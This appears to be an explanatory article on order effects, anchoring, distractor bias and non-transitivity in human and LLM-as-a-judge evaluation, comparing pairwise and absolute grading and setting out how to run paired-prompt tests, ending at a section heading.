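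The same study indirectly tests whether the effect is stronger between more similar cases. Drop resembles Switch more than Push does, since neither Drop nor Switch involves physical contact. Putting Switch second raised the share of people who gave both cases the same rating from 24% to 45% when the other case was Push, and from 46% to 70% when it was Drop. The increases are almost equal, so greater similarity didn't clearly strengthen the effect. However, people objected less to Drop, so they had less disapproval to carry over to Switch, which may have offset the greater similarity.

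Schwitzgebel and Cushman also used pairs of disaster scenarios that differed mainly in whether they described the outcomes as lives saved or as deaths. When philosophers saw such a scenario first, 79% chose the riskier program if the question mentioned deaths, and 32% if it mentioned lives saved. When they saw it after a scenario with the opposite wording, their choices moved closer to 50% under both wordings. An evaluator who puts both halves of a prompt pair into one conversation could therefore underestimate how much the wording matters.

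### Why Switch moves more than Push

When people judged a single case, 80% rejected Push and 85% accepted Switch. Opinion about Push was therefore slightly less lopsided, so lopsidedness does not explain why judgements of Push change less than judgements of Switch.

Wiegmann and colleagues propose two other explanations. The first is that people feel a need to justify a prohibition but rarely a permission. Someone who rejects Push may think "you must not kill an innocent person" and apply this rule to Switch, whereas someone who accepts Switch has no rule to carry forward. The second is that Push provokes a strong emotion, which keeps the judgement of Push stable and affects judgements of the cases that follow. The results are consistent with either explanation or both.

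Sam Rickless suggested another possibility in a comment on *The Instability of Professional Philosophers' Endorsement* (Schwitzgebel 2012). Switch can be described as both an action that kills someone and a diversion of an existing threat. Seeing Push first may draw attention to the action, and seeing Switch first to the diversion. Push has no second description of this kind, so there is less to reinterpret.

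If Rickless's explanation is right, judgements of ambiguous items should change most. A grader's score for an accurate but incomplete response might then depend on whether the previous response drew attention to accuracy or completeness. The explanation based on prohibitions predicts that bad responses should affect judgements of later good ones more than good responses affect judgements of later bad ones. Neither explanation is likely to cover every case, because Schwitzgebel reports order effects in the opposite direction for two scenarios contrasting harmful actions with harmful omissions.

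### Does expertise protect?

Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012), in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, compared professional philosophers with two other groups and found order effects of similar size in all three, even though philosophers know these cases well and many teach them. According to Daily Nous' *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments* (2021), later research has confirmed the finding.

The 2015 study examined conditions in which expertise might reduce order effects. Philosophers who said they knew the trolley problem, had expertise in it or already held a stable opinion were no less affected than other philosophers. Among professors who specialized in ethics, the share giving both cases the same rating rose from 26% to 56% when Switch came second, compared with a rise from 42% to 52% among the remaining philosophers. The difference between the two groups wasn't statistically significant,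 so it doesn't show that ethicists are more susceptible to order effects, but it doesn't support the idea that they are less susceptible either. Philosophers showed a weak, nonsignificant trend toward smaller effects than non-philosophers.

Half of the participants had to wait at least 15 seconds before answering and were asked to imagine other versions of the case. They took about twice as long as the others, but the order effect was no smaller.

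Kauppinen, in *Who's Afraid of Trolleys?*, replies that these experiments don't test philosophers' actual skill. Philosophers normally consider several cases in parallel, as tests of a particular theory, and revise their first reactions in light of principles and criticism. This is a fair objection to conclusions about moral philosophy as a whole. It gives less reason to trust expert graders who score one response after another, because that procedure is closer to the experiments than to philosophical practice.

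### When an earlier item may rightly change a judgement

A second reply is that later judgements may be better informed. Someone who has read Push may learn from it a moral consideration that also applies to Switch. Horne and Livengood argue in *Ordering effects, updating effects, and the specter of global skepticism* (2017) that if sensitivity to order made judgements unreliable, we would also have to distrust memory, testimony, perception and careful reasoning, which are sensitive to order in the same way.

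Learning of this kind can justify only some order effects, however. Sarnoff (2025) notes in *The Structure of Sequential Updating* that under Bayesian reasoning, the standard theory of how to revise beliefs in the light of evidence, the same evidence should lead to the same conclusion in whatever order it arrives. Ratings of Switch can reasonably differ depending on whether someone has read Push yet, but people who have read both cases should hold the same opinions on average, whichever came first.

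The 2012 study tested this by asking participants, after all the cases, whether using someone's death as a means to save others is worse than causing it as a side effect. This principle, the Doctrine of the Double Effect, would justify treating Push and Switch differently. Among philosophers, 62% of those who had seen Switch first endorsed the principle, compared with 46% of those who had seen Push first. Endorsement ranged from 70% to 28% when the order of a second pair of cases also varied. Everyone had read the same cases by then, so it is hard to attribute these differences to learning.

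But the result didn't replicate. In 2015, 59% of philosophers endorsed the principle after seeing Switch first and 62% after seeing the other case first. The later study used different accompanying cases, and only 66 philosophers took part under conditions close to the original, too few for a fair comparison. The order effect on individual cases is well supported, but it is uncertain whether the effect lasts once people have read all the cases. The reply from learning depends on whether it does.

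An evaluator can test a grader in a similar way by asking for new scores after the grader has seen every response. Suppose one kettle answer warns that a certain descaler damages aluminum, which the grader didn't know. The warning should lower the score of any answer that recommends the descaler, including answers the grader has already scored. If the new scores match across different orders, the grader was probably learning, but any remaining differences are still order effects.

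Whether an earlier response should affect a later score also depends on the type of scale. An excellent earlier response is relevant if the grader has to say how the next one ranks in the batch, but not if the rubric gives a 5 to any answer with complete and correct steps.

### Earlier scores in a model's prompt

Models may be easier to sway than people on moral questions. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* cites a 2025 study by Cheung, Maier and Lieder in which changing the framing shifted language models' responses to moral dilemmas by 45%, compared with 5% for people. That study changed how the dilemmas were presented, so it doesn't show that reading Push would change a model's verdict on Switch.

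There is more direct evidence on earlier scores. For *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, researchers at the communications company Infobip had eight models grade 20 fixed answers, covering summaries, code reviews, creative writing and factual questions. They used three versions of the prompt:

- The first contained only the task, the answer and the rubric.
- The second added a note that the answer was a revision.
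- The third added the revision note, an attempt number from 1 to 4 and an earlier score.

The researchers drew the earlier score at random from 0 to 3.99, so it was always below the 4.0 needed to accept an answer. They made 192,000 calls in total. The table compares the third version with the first.

| Judge | Average change in score (0–5 scale) | 95% interval | Change in acceptance rate (percentage points) |
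|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | −0.71 | −1.14 to −0.25 | −22.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | −0.41 | −0.46 to −0.36 | −14.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | −0.27 | −0.33 to −0.22 | −4.4 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | −0.25 | −0.30 to −0.21 | −3.1 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | −0.23 | −0.32 to −0.15 | −8.9 |
| Gemma 2 9B | −0.07 | −0.13 to −0.001 | −5.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −0.03 | −0.05 to −0.001 | +0.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.01 | −0.05 to 0.04 | +4.2 |

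Seven of the eight models gave lower scores, with shifts of up to 0.71 standard deviations for Llama 3.2 3B and 0.67 for GPT-4.1. The effect was weakest for code reviews. All eight models date from 2024 or 2025, and their results vary too much to be a reliable guide to how a newer judge would behave.

It is less certain that the value of the earlier score pulled the new scores down. The third prompt also added an attempt number, and every earlier score was a failing one, so a judge might mark down an answer because it seems to have failed before. If so, an earlier score of 1.0 should lower the new score about as much as a 3.9 would. If the judge is instead drawn toward the earlier score's value, the 1.0 should lower the new score more.

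GPT-4.1 showed both patterns. On one piece of creative writing, its average fell from 5.00 to 4.36, and the size of the earlier score made almost no difference. On one summary, each extra point in the earlier score raised the new score by about 0.27 points, not far from the 0.36 in the wheel experiment. A straight line through those results gives a score of about 3.42 after a 1.0 and 4.20 after a 3.9, compared with 4.25 with no earlier score. That looks like true anchoring, since an earlier score close to the judge's own hardly changed it. Testing earlier scores above 4 would help distinguish anchoring from a penalty for past failure, because only anchoring should raise some grades.

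The researchers also tried two instructions on that summary. Asking GPT-4.1 to analyze each criterion before scoring increased the drop from 0.43 to 0.63 points. When it was told to disregard the earlier score, the size of that score no longer affected its rating, but the average still fell by 0.46 points, so the instruction seems to have stopped the anchoring but not the penalty.

Earlier labels can have a similar effect. Infobip used GPT-4.1 to recheck 441 messages that an older model had sorted into three compliance categories, with human labels as the correct answers. On the 222 messages the older model got wrong, GPT-4.1 was right 21.6% of the time without seeing the mistaken label and 11.3% of the time when it saw it. A revision note alone made little difference (23.0%). On the other 219 messages, a false earlier label reduced accuracy from 76.3% to 68.5%. The warning worked better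 here, and accuracy was 74.4% with or without a false label in the prompt.

A second check is useful only if it can catch mistakes in the first. In this test, showing the checker the first result reduced the number of corrections by about half.

### Several judgements in one context

A model can also be influenced by scores it has just written. In *Large Language Models are Inconsistent and Biased Evaluators*, Stureborg, Alikaniotis and Suhara (2024) had GPT-4 score news summaries for coherence, consistency with the article, fluency and relevance, in that order and in a single output. Its coherence and consistency scores had a correlation of 0.979, compared with 0.315 for human experts' scores.

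The high correlation does not establish anchoring, because GPT-4 might have formed one overall impression of each summary and used it for every score. Changing the order of the criteria is a better test. When GPT-3.5 Turbo scored coherence first, its agreement with experts (Kendall's tau) was 0.400, compared with 0.391, 0.359 and 0.368 when it scored coherence second, third and fourth. This suggests that scoring other criteria first slightly reduced its agreement with experts. Both models are now several generations old.

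When a model grades a batch of different responses, earlier items can move its threshold for acceptance. Suppose a judge accepts any response that seems better than the average of the batch so far. The middling kettle answer would then pass after the poor answer and fail after the excellent one, even if the judge perceived its quality correctly both times. The contrast effect in Li and Ding's test with research proposals is consistent with such a threshold. Xie and Alanwar's random batches show that the batch matters, but not which way it moves the threshold.

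In batch grading, both the earlier responses and the judge's own verdicts on them can influence its later scores. An evaluator can separate the two effects by replacing the earlier verdicts in the prompt but not the responses. If the next score follows the replaced verdicts, the judge is reacting to those verdicts and not only to the quality of the earlier responses.

### Grading each item in a fresh context

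Grading each response in a new conversation removes this source of order effects, provided the system doesn't add stored notes or earlier results to the prompt. The model can't compare a response with something that isn't in its context, and its weights don't change between calls. This method isn't available for human graders, who can't choose to forget the previous response. A fresh context doesn't remove the effects of rubric order, and it wouldn't have helped in the Infobip experiment, where each call was already separate but the prompt contained the earlier score.

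The disadvantage of separate contexts is that the judge has to interpret the scale from scratch for each response, so it may score one strictly and another leniently. In a shared context, a judge that happens to be strict on one run may be equally strict with every response, and this strictness cancels out when the evaluator compares scores.

This variation can easily hide the difference between near-identical responses. If each score varies between runs with a standard deviation of 0.5, and one response is truly better by 0.1 points, the difference between two single scores has a standard deviation of about 0.7, seven times the true gap. The evaluator would need about 190 scores for each response to reduce the 95% margin of error on the difference to 0.1.

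Models also tend to reuse a few scores. When Stureborg and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 for ratings from 1 to 100, the models gave 90 and 95 far more often than nearby numbers and rarely went below 60. Two versions of a story that differ by a line could easily both get a 90. Repeated ratings by GPT-4 also agreed less with one another than human experts' ratings did (Krippendorff's alpha was 0.587 against 0.659, where 1 is perfect agreement).

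An evaluator can make the scale more consistent by including the same scored examples in every prompt, though the examples may also act as anchors. Because the examples never change, any shift they cause can't depend on the order of grading, but it can still affect weak and strong responses differently.

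## Comparing in pairs or scoring one at a time

A judge that scores two similar answers to the kettle question in separate contexts may give both an 8 out of 10. A judge that sees them together can notice that only one includes how often to descale, but also that one sounds more confident, which shouldn't affect the verdict. The choice of method therefore depends partly on which differences stand out when the responses are side by side.

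### Joint and separate evaluation in people

*Preference Reversals Between Joint and Separate Evaluations of Options* (Hsee, Loewenstein and colleagues, 1999) distinguishes joint evaluation, in which people compare several options side by side, from separate evaluation, in which they judge each option in isolation. The two can produce opposite preferences.

In *Less Is Better*, Hsee (1998) asked people to value two sets of dinnerware. The smaller set had 24 intact pieces. The larger one had the same 24 pieces, plus seven more intact ones and nine broken ones. According to *Less is better effect*, a short reference entry on the study, people who saw only the smaller set would pay more for it than people who saw only the larger set would pay for theirs, while people who saw both would pay more for the larger one.

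Hsee (1996), in *The evaluability hypothesis*, attributes such reversals to how easily people can judge each attribute on its own. In one of his experiments, one used music dictionary had 10,000 entries and an intact cover, while another had 20,000 entries and a torn cover. Few people know whether 10,000 entries is a lot, but anyone can see that a torn cover is bad. People therefore base their price on the cover when they see one dictionary, but can compare the numbers of entries when they see both.

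SIPS's *Interpreting studies where the main finding replicates but not the control condition* (2025) describes a replication with 403 people, who again valued the lesser option more when they judged the options separately, in all three scenarios tested. The evidence that people prefer the better option when they see both was weaker, and for the dinnerware that preference wasn't statistically significant.

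Joint evaluation can also reduce bias. In *When Performance Trumps Gender Bias*, Bohnet, van Geen and Bazerman (2016) had participants act as employers and consider candidates for a math or a verbal task. Gender stereotypes about the task influenced the employers who evaluated one candidate at a time, while those who compared candidates relied more on past performance.

The evaluability hypothesis can explain this result, but it also implies that joint evaluation could increase bias in other cases. A candidate's past score is relevant but hard to interpret alone, so comparing candidates makes it more useful. If two responses are equally accurate, comparing them shows no relevant difference, and the judge may give more weight to a small difference in tone that it would have ignored when scoring each response separately.

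### Assertive, wordy and flattering rewrites

Tripathi and colleagues tested language models for this second effect, which they call distracted evaluation. They used three distractors, features that shouldn't affect the verdict: assertiveness (a confident, authoritative tone), prolixity (longer and more complex wording) and sycophancy (an overly agreeable or flattering tone).

The first test used 400 prompts, each with a question and three formatting rules that a program could check, such as writing exactly three paragraphs. GPT-4 wrote a response that followed all three rules, then rewrote it to include a distractor. The judge was told to consider only the formatting rules, so the two versions were equally good and the correct verdict was always a tie.

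The second test used MT-Bench, where no program can check the answers. It had three steps:

1. The judge stated which of two responses it preferred.
2. Another model, o3-mini, added a distractor to the response that the judge had liked less, with instructions not to change the facts or correct any mistakes.
3. The judge evaluated the pair again. If it now preferred the rewritten response, the preference had reversed.

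The table gives the results for both tests, with reversals averaged over the three distractors.

| Judge | Ties on equal responses, scores | Ties on equal responses, pairs | Reversals on MT-Bench, scores | Reversals on MT-Bench, pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 84.6% | 2.4% | 9.3% | 32.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 93.2% | 3.2% | 8.8% | 37.8% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 86.5% | 6.5% | 10.2% | 38.0% |
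| Qwen2.5 72B | 88.0% | 7.3% | 8.9% | 32.3% |

On average, a distractor reversed 35% of pairwise preferences and 9% of preferences based on absolute scores. Each pairwise result already combines both orders, so these reversals did not come from swapping the order of the responses.

Some of the 35% may be legitimate changes in preference. The rates for assertiveness, prolixity and sycophancy were almost identical (35.5%, 35.2% and 34.9%), which would be a coincidence if the judges had three separate biases. A simpler explanation is that they preferred something all the rewrites shared, such as o3-mini's more polished prose. Many of the original answers came from weak models like Alpaca-13B, so the polish may have improved them. Testing a neutral rewrite by o3-mini would show how much of the effect is unrelated to the distractors.

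The difference in ties is also partly due to how ties were counted. Two responses scored separately tied whenever their scores were identical, but a pair tied only if the judge chose the tie option. The judge still produced a winner when it had no clear preference between A and B, or when it favored a different response in each order.

### Are scores robust or only coarse?

A low reversal rate could mean that a distractor hardly affects a score, or that the scale is too coarse to show the effect. Suppose an assertive tone raises a judge's opinion of a response by 0.1 points, and the judge then rounds to a whole number. If the unrounded opinions are spread evenly between whole numbers, the extra 0.1 changes the rounded score in 10% of cases. The other 90% are ties, which is close to what Tripathi and colleagues found. In a pairwise comparison without random variation, the same 0.1 could decide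 every verdict between two otherwise equal responses.

In this example, both methods have the same bias, and rounding doesn't remove it from an average. A one-point increase in 10% of cases raises the mean score by 0.1, just as the unrounded bias would. An evaluator who compares two systems by their mean scores over thousands of prompts could still reward the more assertive one, even though the bias changes few individual scores.

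In a better test, Tripathi and colleagues also compared responses that followed all the formatting rules with responses that broke one, two or three of them. Without a distractor, both methods usually identified the better response, especially when the other broke several rules. When they made the worse response more assertive, pairwise accuracy fell sharply for responses that broke one or two rules, but scoring accuracy hardly changed. The scale was therefore fine enough to reflect one broken rule out of three, even when the tone was assertive, though a broken rule is a much larger difference than a changed line in a bakery story.

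Stable scores may also be wrong. Tripathi and colleagues ranked six models by their MT-Bench answers, then made the answers of the three lowest-ranked models more assertive. Those models rose considerably in the ranking based on pairwise verdicts, while the ranking based on scores changed less. But the scores had put GPT-4 in the bottom three, and human votes on MT-Bench put it first.

### Answers that only look better

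Jeong, Park and colleagues (2025), in *The Comparative Trap*, provide stronger evidence that pairwise comparison itself can mislead a judge. They used LLMBar-Adversarial, a set of 319 pairs in which one response follows the user's instruction and the other looks good but doesn't follow it. For example, a user asks for the derivative of 2x² + 5x, and one response is simply "4x + 5" while the other gives a wrong answer in a friendly full sentence. They also used 1,131 ordinary pairs from MT-Bench. The table shows how often each judge agreed with the human choice.

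| Judge | LLMBar, scores | LLMBar, pairs | MT-Bench, scores | MT-Bench, pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 52.4% | 36.1% | 51.6% | 60.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 78.1% | 68.0% | 61.7% | 67.2% |
| GPT-4 | 82.8% | 77.7% | 54.6% | 67.9% |
| GPT-4o | 87.8% | 85.9% | 52.3% | 69.4% |

Scoring one at a time was more accurate than comparing in pairs on the deceptive pairs and less accurate on the ordinary ones, except with Llama 3.1 8B, where it was more accurate on both. GPT-3.5 Turbo's 36.1% is well below the 50% that random choice would give, so the comparison biased it toward the wrong answer.

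On LLMBar, Jeong and colleagues weighted each possible score by its probability, which gives fine-grained results and almost no ties, so coarse scores can't explain the advantage of pairwise comparison there. On MT-Bench they used the score the judge printed, which probably led to ties on many pairs where people had a preference. Some of the advantage on MT-Bench may therefore come from the coarse scale rather than from comparing in pairs.

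The disadvantage of pairwise comparison on LLMBar was also much smaller for the strongest judge, GPT-4o, whose 1.9-point difference amounts to about six of the 319 pairs. All these models are several generations old, so the results show a kind of error to look for but are weak evidence of how often a current model makes it.

Jeong and colleagues read the explanations for 100 wrong pairwise verdicts and found that 64 accurately described the flaws of the response the judge chose. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 85.9% to 83.1% when it was asked to explain strengths and weaknesses before its verdict, but having the judge assess each response separately before comparing them helped most models. These results suggest that many of the errors arise when the judge weighs the differences, after it has found them.

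### A winner despite similar scores

Yagubyan had two judges, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, compare the same two answers repeatedly, and they gave their most common verdict about 86% of the time. The judges also scored each answer alone from 1 to 10. The averages of each answer's 50 scores differed by only 0.19 points for GPT-4o-mini and 0.36 for GPT-4.1-mini. Yagubyan concludes that a forced choice can amplify tiny or nonexistent differences.

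The results support the claim that the differences are small, but not that they don't exist. Repeated scores for the same answer had a standard deviation of about 0.60, so the difference between two averages of 50 scores has a standard error of about 0.12. If every pair of answers were equally good, chance alone would produce an average gap of about 0.10. The actual gaps were roughly two and four times as large, so at least some of the answers probably differed in the judges' own scores.

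Yagubyan also tested whether one set of answers scored higher overall and found no significant difference. One set came from GPT-4o-mini and the other from GPT-4o, so this test compares the two models' performance across all the questions. If GPT-4o-mini gave the better answer to half of them and GPT-4o to the other half, the overall difference could be zero even if the gap on every question were real.

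Pairwise verdicts were still much more consistent than the scores would predict. With a gap of 0.36 points and a standard deviation of 0.60, comparing one unrounded score for each answer would favor the answer with the higher average about two thirds of the time. Seeing both answers may have made a real difference clearer, or the judges may have reacted consistently to something irrelevant, such as style. The study can't distinguish these explanations because it has no independent measure of which answer was better.

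It also covers only 29 tasks and two small judge models from one company. Its pairwise disagreements reflect both order effects and chance, and GPT-4o-mini may have favored its own answers.

### The case for pairs

Evaluators often use pairwise comparison because it agrees well with human rankings. But the human judgements in MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena mostly come from people comparing responses side by side, so a pairwise judge may agree with them partly because it shares the biases of that format. For example, if people favor a confident tone when comparing responses, a model judge with the same bias will look accurate.

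Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, makes a different argument for pairs, based on what happens when a system generates several responses and uses a judge to pick the best. GPT-5 scored four responses to each of 5,000 prompts from 0 to 100. Its scores had a correlation of 0.47 with a set of reference scores, which many developers would consider acceptable. The usefulness of its choices is measured by recovery:

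recovery = (quality of the judge's choice − quality of a random choice) / (quality of the best response − quality of a random choice)

Recovery is 100% for a judge that always picks the best response and 0% for one that picks at random. GPT-5's recovery was 21%. It picked the best of the four responses 31.6% of the time, compared with 25% for a random choice.

The correlation was misleading because most of it came from differences between prompts. Suppose all responses to an easy prompt deserve about 90 and all responses to a hard one deserve about 30. A judge that gives every response 90 or 30 depending on its prompt will agree closely with the reference scores, even though it can't distinguish between responses to the same prompt. When Landesberg compared only responses to the same prompt, the correlation fell to 0.27.

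Ties also made the choice harder. GPT-5 used only about 20 different values on the 0 to 100 scale, and it gave both responses the same score in about two thirds of pairs. For 7,000 pairs, Landesberg also asked GPT-5 directly which response was better, allowing ties. Ties fell from 59.8% to 3.9%, and recovery rose from 21.1% to 61.2%. The sample included 500 pairs with a deliberately unhelpful response, which raises the recovery figures but doesn't explain the difference between the methods.

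In 3,662 cases, the two responses received tied scores but had different reference scores. The pairwise judge chose a winner in 97.9% of these cases and was right 78.5% of the time. It could therefore recognize differences that the tied scores had hidden, which is direct evidence that scores are stable at least partly because the scale is coarse. However, accuracy fell from 94.1% for large gaps to 66.3% for small ones, so for responses that barely differ, pairwise comparison replaces many ties with verdicts that are wrong about a third of the time.

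Good agreement on an easy set of responses is weak evidence that a judge can choose between similar ones. When Landesberg added the deliberately unhelpful responses to the main comparison, the correlation of GPT-5's scores rose from 0.47 to 0.82 and their recovery rose from 21% to 67%, although the judge was no better at choosing between similar responses than before.

Pairwise comparison also loses some of its advantage with more than two candidates. Comparing every pair of four responses takes six calls, or 12 if each pair is judged in both orders, while scoring them takes four. In a test that compared every pair and accounted for token use, pairwise comparison did worse than scoring for both GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-5, although the GPT-5 test was only a pilot. On a shared sample of 500 prompts, recovery from scores alone ranged from 18.6% with Llama 3.3 70B as the judge to 69.4% with GPT-5.2.

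### Preferences that go in a circle

Scores always put responses in a consistent order, apart from ties. In pairwise comparison, a judge can prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, which makes its preferences non-transitive and leaves no best response.

Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, measured how often this happens with sets of three models answering the same prompts. They ran each comparison twice in each order and averaged the judge's probabilities. GPT-4-Turbo's verdicts were non-transitive on 4.0% of prompts when the models were far apart in quality and on 8.5% when all three were similar. For GPT-3.5-Turbo the rate was 21–23% in every case. Tripathi and colleagues found rates of 7.6% for Llama 3 70B and 10.8% for Llama 3 8B on another dataset.

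A judge that tossed a coin for each pair would produce a circle 25% of the time, because two of the eight possible sets of verdicts are circular. GPT-3.5-Turbo's rate was close to that, which fits the researchers' suggestion that it couldn't tell the responses apart. GPT-4-Turbo did much better, but its rate of circles doubled when the models being compared were similar, so circles are most likely when responses are nearly identical.

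Position bias can cause circular preferences when each pair appears in only one order. If a judge always prefers the first response and sees A before B, B before C, and C before A, it will prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, even if the responses are identical. Xu, Ruis and colleagues found that averaging both orders reduced non-transitivity by 17–44% for stronger judges, compared with choosing one order at random. The remaining circular preferences must have another cause, such as a judge applying different criteria to different pairs.

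Random variation can also produce circles when a judge samples its answers. Suppose a judge has consistent preferences and picks A over B 60% of the time, B over C 60% of the time and A over C 69% of the time. If it compares each pair once, its three verdicts will form a circle about 22% of the time. One circle is therefore poor evidence of inconsistent preferences until the evaluator has repeated the comparisons.

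Non-transitivity matters most when an evaluator compares every model with one fixed baseline, because the ranking can then depend on the baseline. With GPT-4-Turbo as the judge and Llama 3 70B as the baseline, GPT-4o had a win rate of 68% and an older version of GPT-4 had 67%. With Claude 3 Opus as the baseline, the older GPT-4 was ahead, by 72% to 68%. The one-point difference could easily be chance, which weakens the example, but such small differences often decide the ranking of two similar systems. An evaluator who wants to know which of two bakery stories is better should compare them directly instead of comparing each with a third story.

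For a larger set of models, Xu, Ruis and colleagues recommend comparing every model with every other and fitting a Bradley–Terry model. With 20 models, this raised agreement with Chatbot Arena's human ranking (Kendall's tau) from 0.821 to 0.863, so about four more of the 190 pairs of models were in the same order as in the human ranking. Changing the judge's instructions seems to help less. *ELSPR* (2025) notes that an earlier attempt with six prompt templates brought only limited improvement.

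Ranking several responses in one prompt takes fewer calls, but the judge's preference between two responses can then depend on a third. Tripathi and colleagues had Llama 3 70B rank sets of three responses, then replaced one response in each set. The order of the other two reversed in 7.1% of cases when the replaced response came last in the prompt and in 13.5% when it came first. For Llama 3 8B, the rates were 10.5% and 17.0%. Some of these reversals may be random variation, but that wouldn't easily explain why they were more common when the replaced response came first.

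### Order effects in absolute grading

Absolute grading also has an order effect, because a judge may favor a score based on where it appears in the rubric. Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues found this bias by balancing the order of the scores in the rubric, and also tested whether it changes which response wins. For each prompt, they had the judge grade four responses ten times each and ranked them by average score, using either the standard rubric order every time or ten balanced orders. The top response differed between the two methods on 15–41% of prompts, depending on the judge and the dataset.

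Position bias probably doesn't account for all of those changes. GPT-OSS-120B showed almost no position bias, but its top candidate still changed on 21–38% of prompts. With the judge's randomness turned off, scoring a candidate ten times in the same order nearly always gives the same whole number, so several candidates can tie for first place. Averaging over ten different orders gives fractional scores that break those ties. When responses are nearly identical, the top candidate may therefore change only because there was no clear winner before.

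Using the same rubric order for every response is fair in that no response gets a better position than another, but the bias may not cancel out. If a judge favors the last option, and that option is a 5, it may give a 5 to two good responses that deserve a 4 and a 5, which hides the difference between them.

A finer scale may reduce ties but make this bias worse. Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues measured the bias with Cramér's V, which is 0 if a judge picks every position equally often and 1 if it always picks the same one. They tested nine-point rubrics on only two of their four datasets, where the bias was higher with nine points than with five for every judge except GPT-OSS-20B, one of six tested. Gemma-3-27B's bias, for example, rose from about 0.15 to 0.22. Weighting the scores by the judge's probabilities gives finer distinctions without adding options to the rubric, but the probabilities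 can have the same position bias.

### Which method suits which question

Pairwise comparison is usually better than scoring one response at a time for finding out whether a judge can detect a difference between two responses. It avoids most of the ties that coarse scores produce, and the evaluator can cancel much of the position bias by presenting each pair in both orders. The evaluator should still check how the winner differs from the other response, especially when the two are equally accurate and one is longer or more assertive.

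A pairwise win rate is a poor measure of how large a difference is. If two stories are identical except for one misspelled word, a careful judge may prefer the correct version in 99% of comparisons, although the difference is trivial. Another pair may differ greatly in plot and style, and the judge may still split 60 to 40 because each story has strengths. The win rate measures how reliably the judge prefers one response, which depends on the judge's randomness as well as the difference in quality. Average scores measure the size of the difference more directly, if the evaluator collects enough of them and the judge uses more than a few points on the scale.

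Research on people gives another reason not to infer the size of a difference from a comparison. Anvari, Olsen and colleagues, in *Misprediction of affective outcomes due to different evaluation modes*, repeated earlier experiments on how people predict their own happiness. According to FORRT's *Distinction Bias*, an entry in a database of replications, people who considered outcomes side by side overestimated how much it would matter to sell 160 books instead of 80, compared with people who considered one outcome alone. They did not overestimate differences between outcomes of different kinds. Predicting happiness differs from judging text, but most users of an AI model also see one response at a time, so they may never notice a change that wins most side-by-side comparisons.

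Absolute grading suits checking a threshold, such as whether a response is accurate enough to publish or contains dangerous advice. A pairwise verdict can't answer this, since both responses may pass or both may fail. The evaluator needs a rubric that defines the threshold, and should vary the order of the rubric's options even if there are only two. In Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues' tests, five of the six judges had a stronger position bias with a two-point rubric than with a five-point one. That bias could decide whether a response close to the threshold passes.

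## Testing whether a model treats near-identical prompts alike

In a paired-prompt test, an evaluator gives a model two prompts that differ in one feature, such as the name of a political party. The responses may differ because the model treats the two cases differently, or only because most models respond differently to the same prompt from one run to the next. The evaluator has to measure this run-to-run variation before attributing a difference to the feature.

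### Running the test

Suppose the evaluator wants to know whether a model is equally willing to mock two parties. The test has four steps:

1. Write two prompts that differ only in the party, such as "Write a poem mocking the Democrats' health plan" and the same request about the Republicans' plan.
2. Run each prompt several times, always in a new conversation, so that one response can't carry over into the next.
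3. Grade each response, in this case as a refusal or not.
4. Compare the difference between the prompts with the variation among repeats of the same prompt.

Suppose the model refuses one prompt in 6 of 20 runs and the other in 9 of 20, a difference of 15 percentage points. The standard error of that difference is:

√(0.30 × 0.70 / 20 + 0.45 × 0.55 / 20) ≈ 0.15

The standard error is as large as the difference. If the true refusal rate were 37.5% for both prompts, two batches of 20 runs would differ by 15 points or more about 40% of the time. If the observed rates were the same over 200 runs of each prompt, the standard error would be about 5 points, and chance would be an unlikely explanation for the difference.

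The evaluator should use the temperature that users get, because temperature 0 could turn refusal rates of 49% and 51% into 0% and 100%.

For poems that the model does write, the evaluator can get the baseline by showing a judge two poems from the same prompt and recording how often it finds one better. If the judge finds a difference in 10% of these pairs and in 25% of pairs from different prompts, ordinary variation doesn't explain the extra 15 points.

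Repeating the same prompt doesn't show how sensitive the model is to wording in general, so the evaluator should also reword each prompt while keeping its meaning and measure how much the refusal rate changes. Similarly, a test of the effect of gender needs several male and several female names, because a model may favor one name over another of the same gender.

Most evaluators care about a whole class of requests, so they have to divide their runs between more prompt pairs and more repeats. With m pairs and n runs of each prompt, the standard error of the average difference is:

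√[(τ² + 2σ²/n) / m]

Here σ² is the variance of a single result, and τ is the standard deviation of the true differences between pairs. The table is based on a refusal rate of about 40% and a τ of 10 points. Every row uses 2,000 responses.

| Prompt pairs | Runs of each prompt | Standard error of the average |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | 2.2 points |
| 100 | 10 | 2.4 points |
| 10 | 100 | 3.8 points |

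Testing more pairs gives a more precise average, but running each prompt only once can't show which pairs the model treats unequally. Running 100 pairs ten times each loses little precision and gives at least a rough idea of which pairs those are.

### Grading the responses together or apart

A judge who sees both poems can notice that one has sharper jokes, but may also be swayed by the order in which they appear (position bias) or exaggerate a trivial difference. Scoring each poem alone avoids these problems, though the judge may then miss the difference in quality.

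Swapping the order of the poems reveals position bias but not exaggeration, since a judge can exaggerate the same small difference in both orders. If the judge also exaggerates small differences between poems about the same party, the repeat baseline rises along with the main result, and the evaluator can look at how far the main result exceeds the baseline.

Neither method protects against political bias in the judge. If the judge favors jokes about one party, the model will appear to write better jokes about that party. Replacing the party names with a placeholder may help, although the content will often reveal the party.

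A judge can also compare a single response with two reference responses. In *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (2026), the judge sees a left-wing and a right-wing response to the user's prompt, then places the model's response between them on a scale from 1 (strongly left-wing) to 5 (strongly right-wing). This shows the direction of a slant, which a quality score doesn't. The judge also scores helpfulness separately, so that a model can't do well by avoiding a conclusion. The order of the two reference responses could still affect the score, and the evaluator would have to swap them to find out.

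### Political even-handedness

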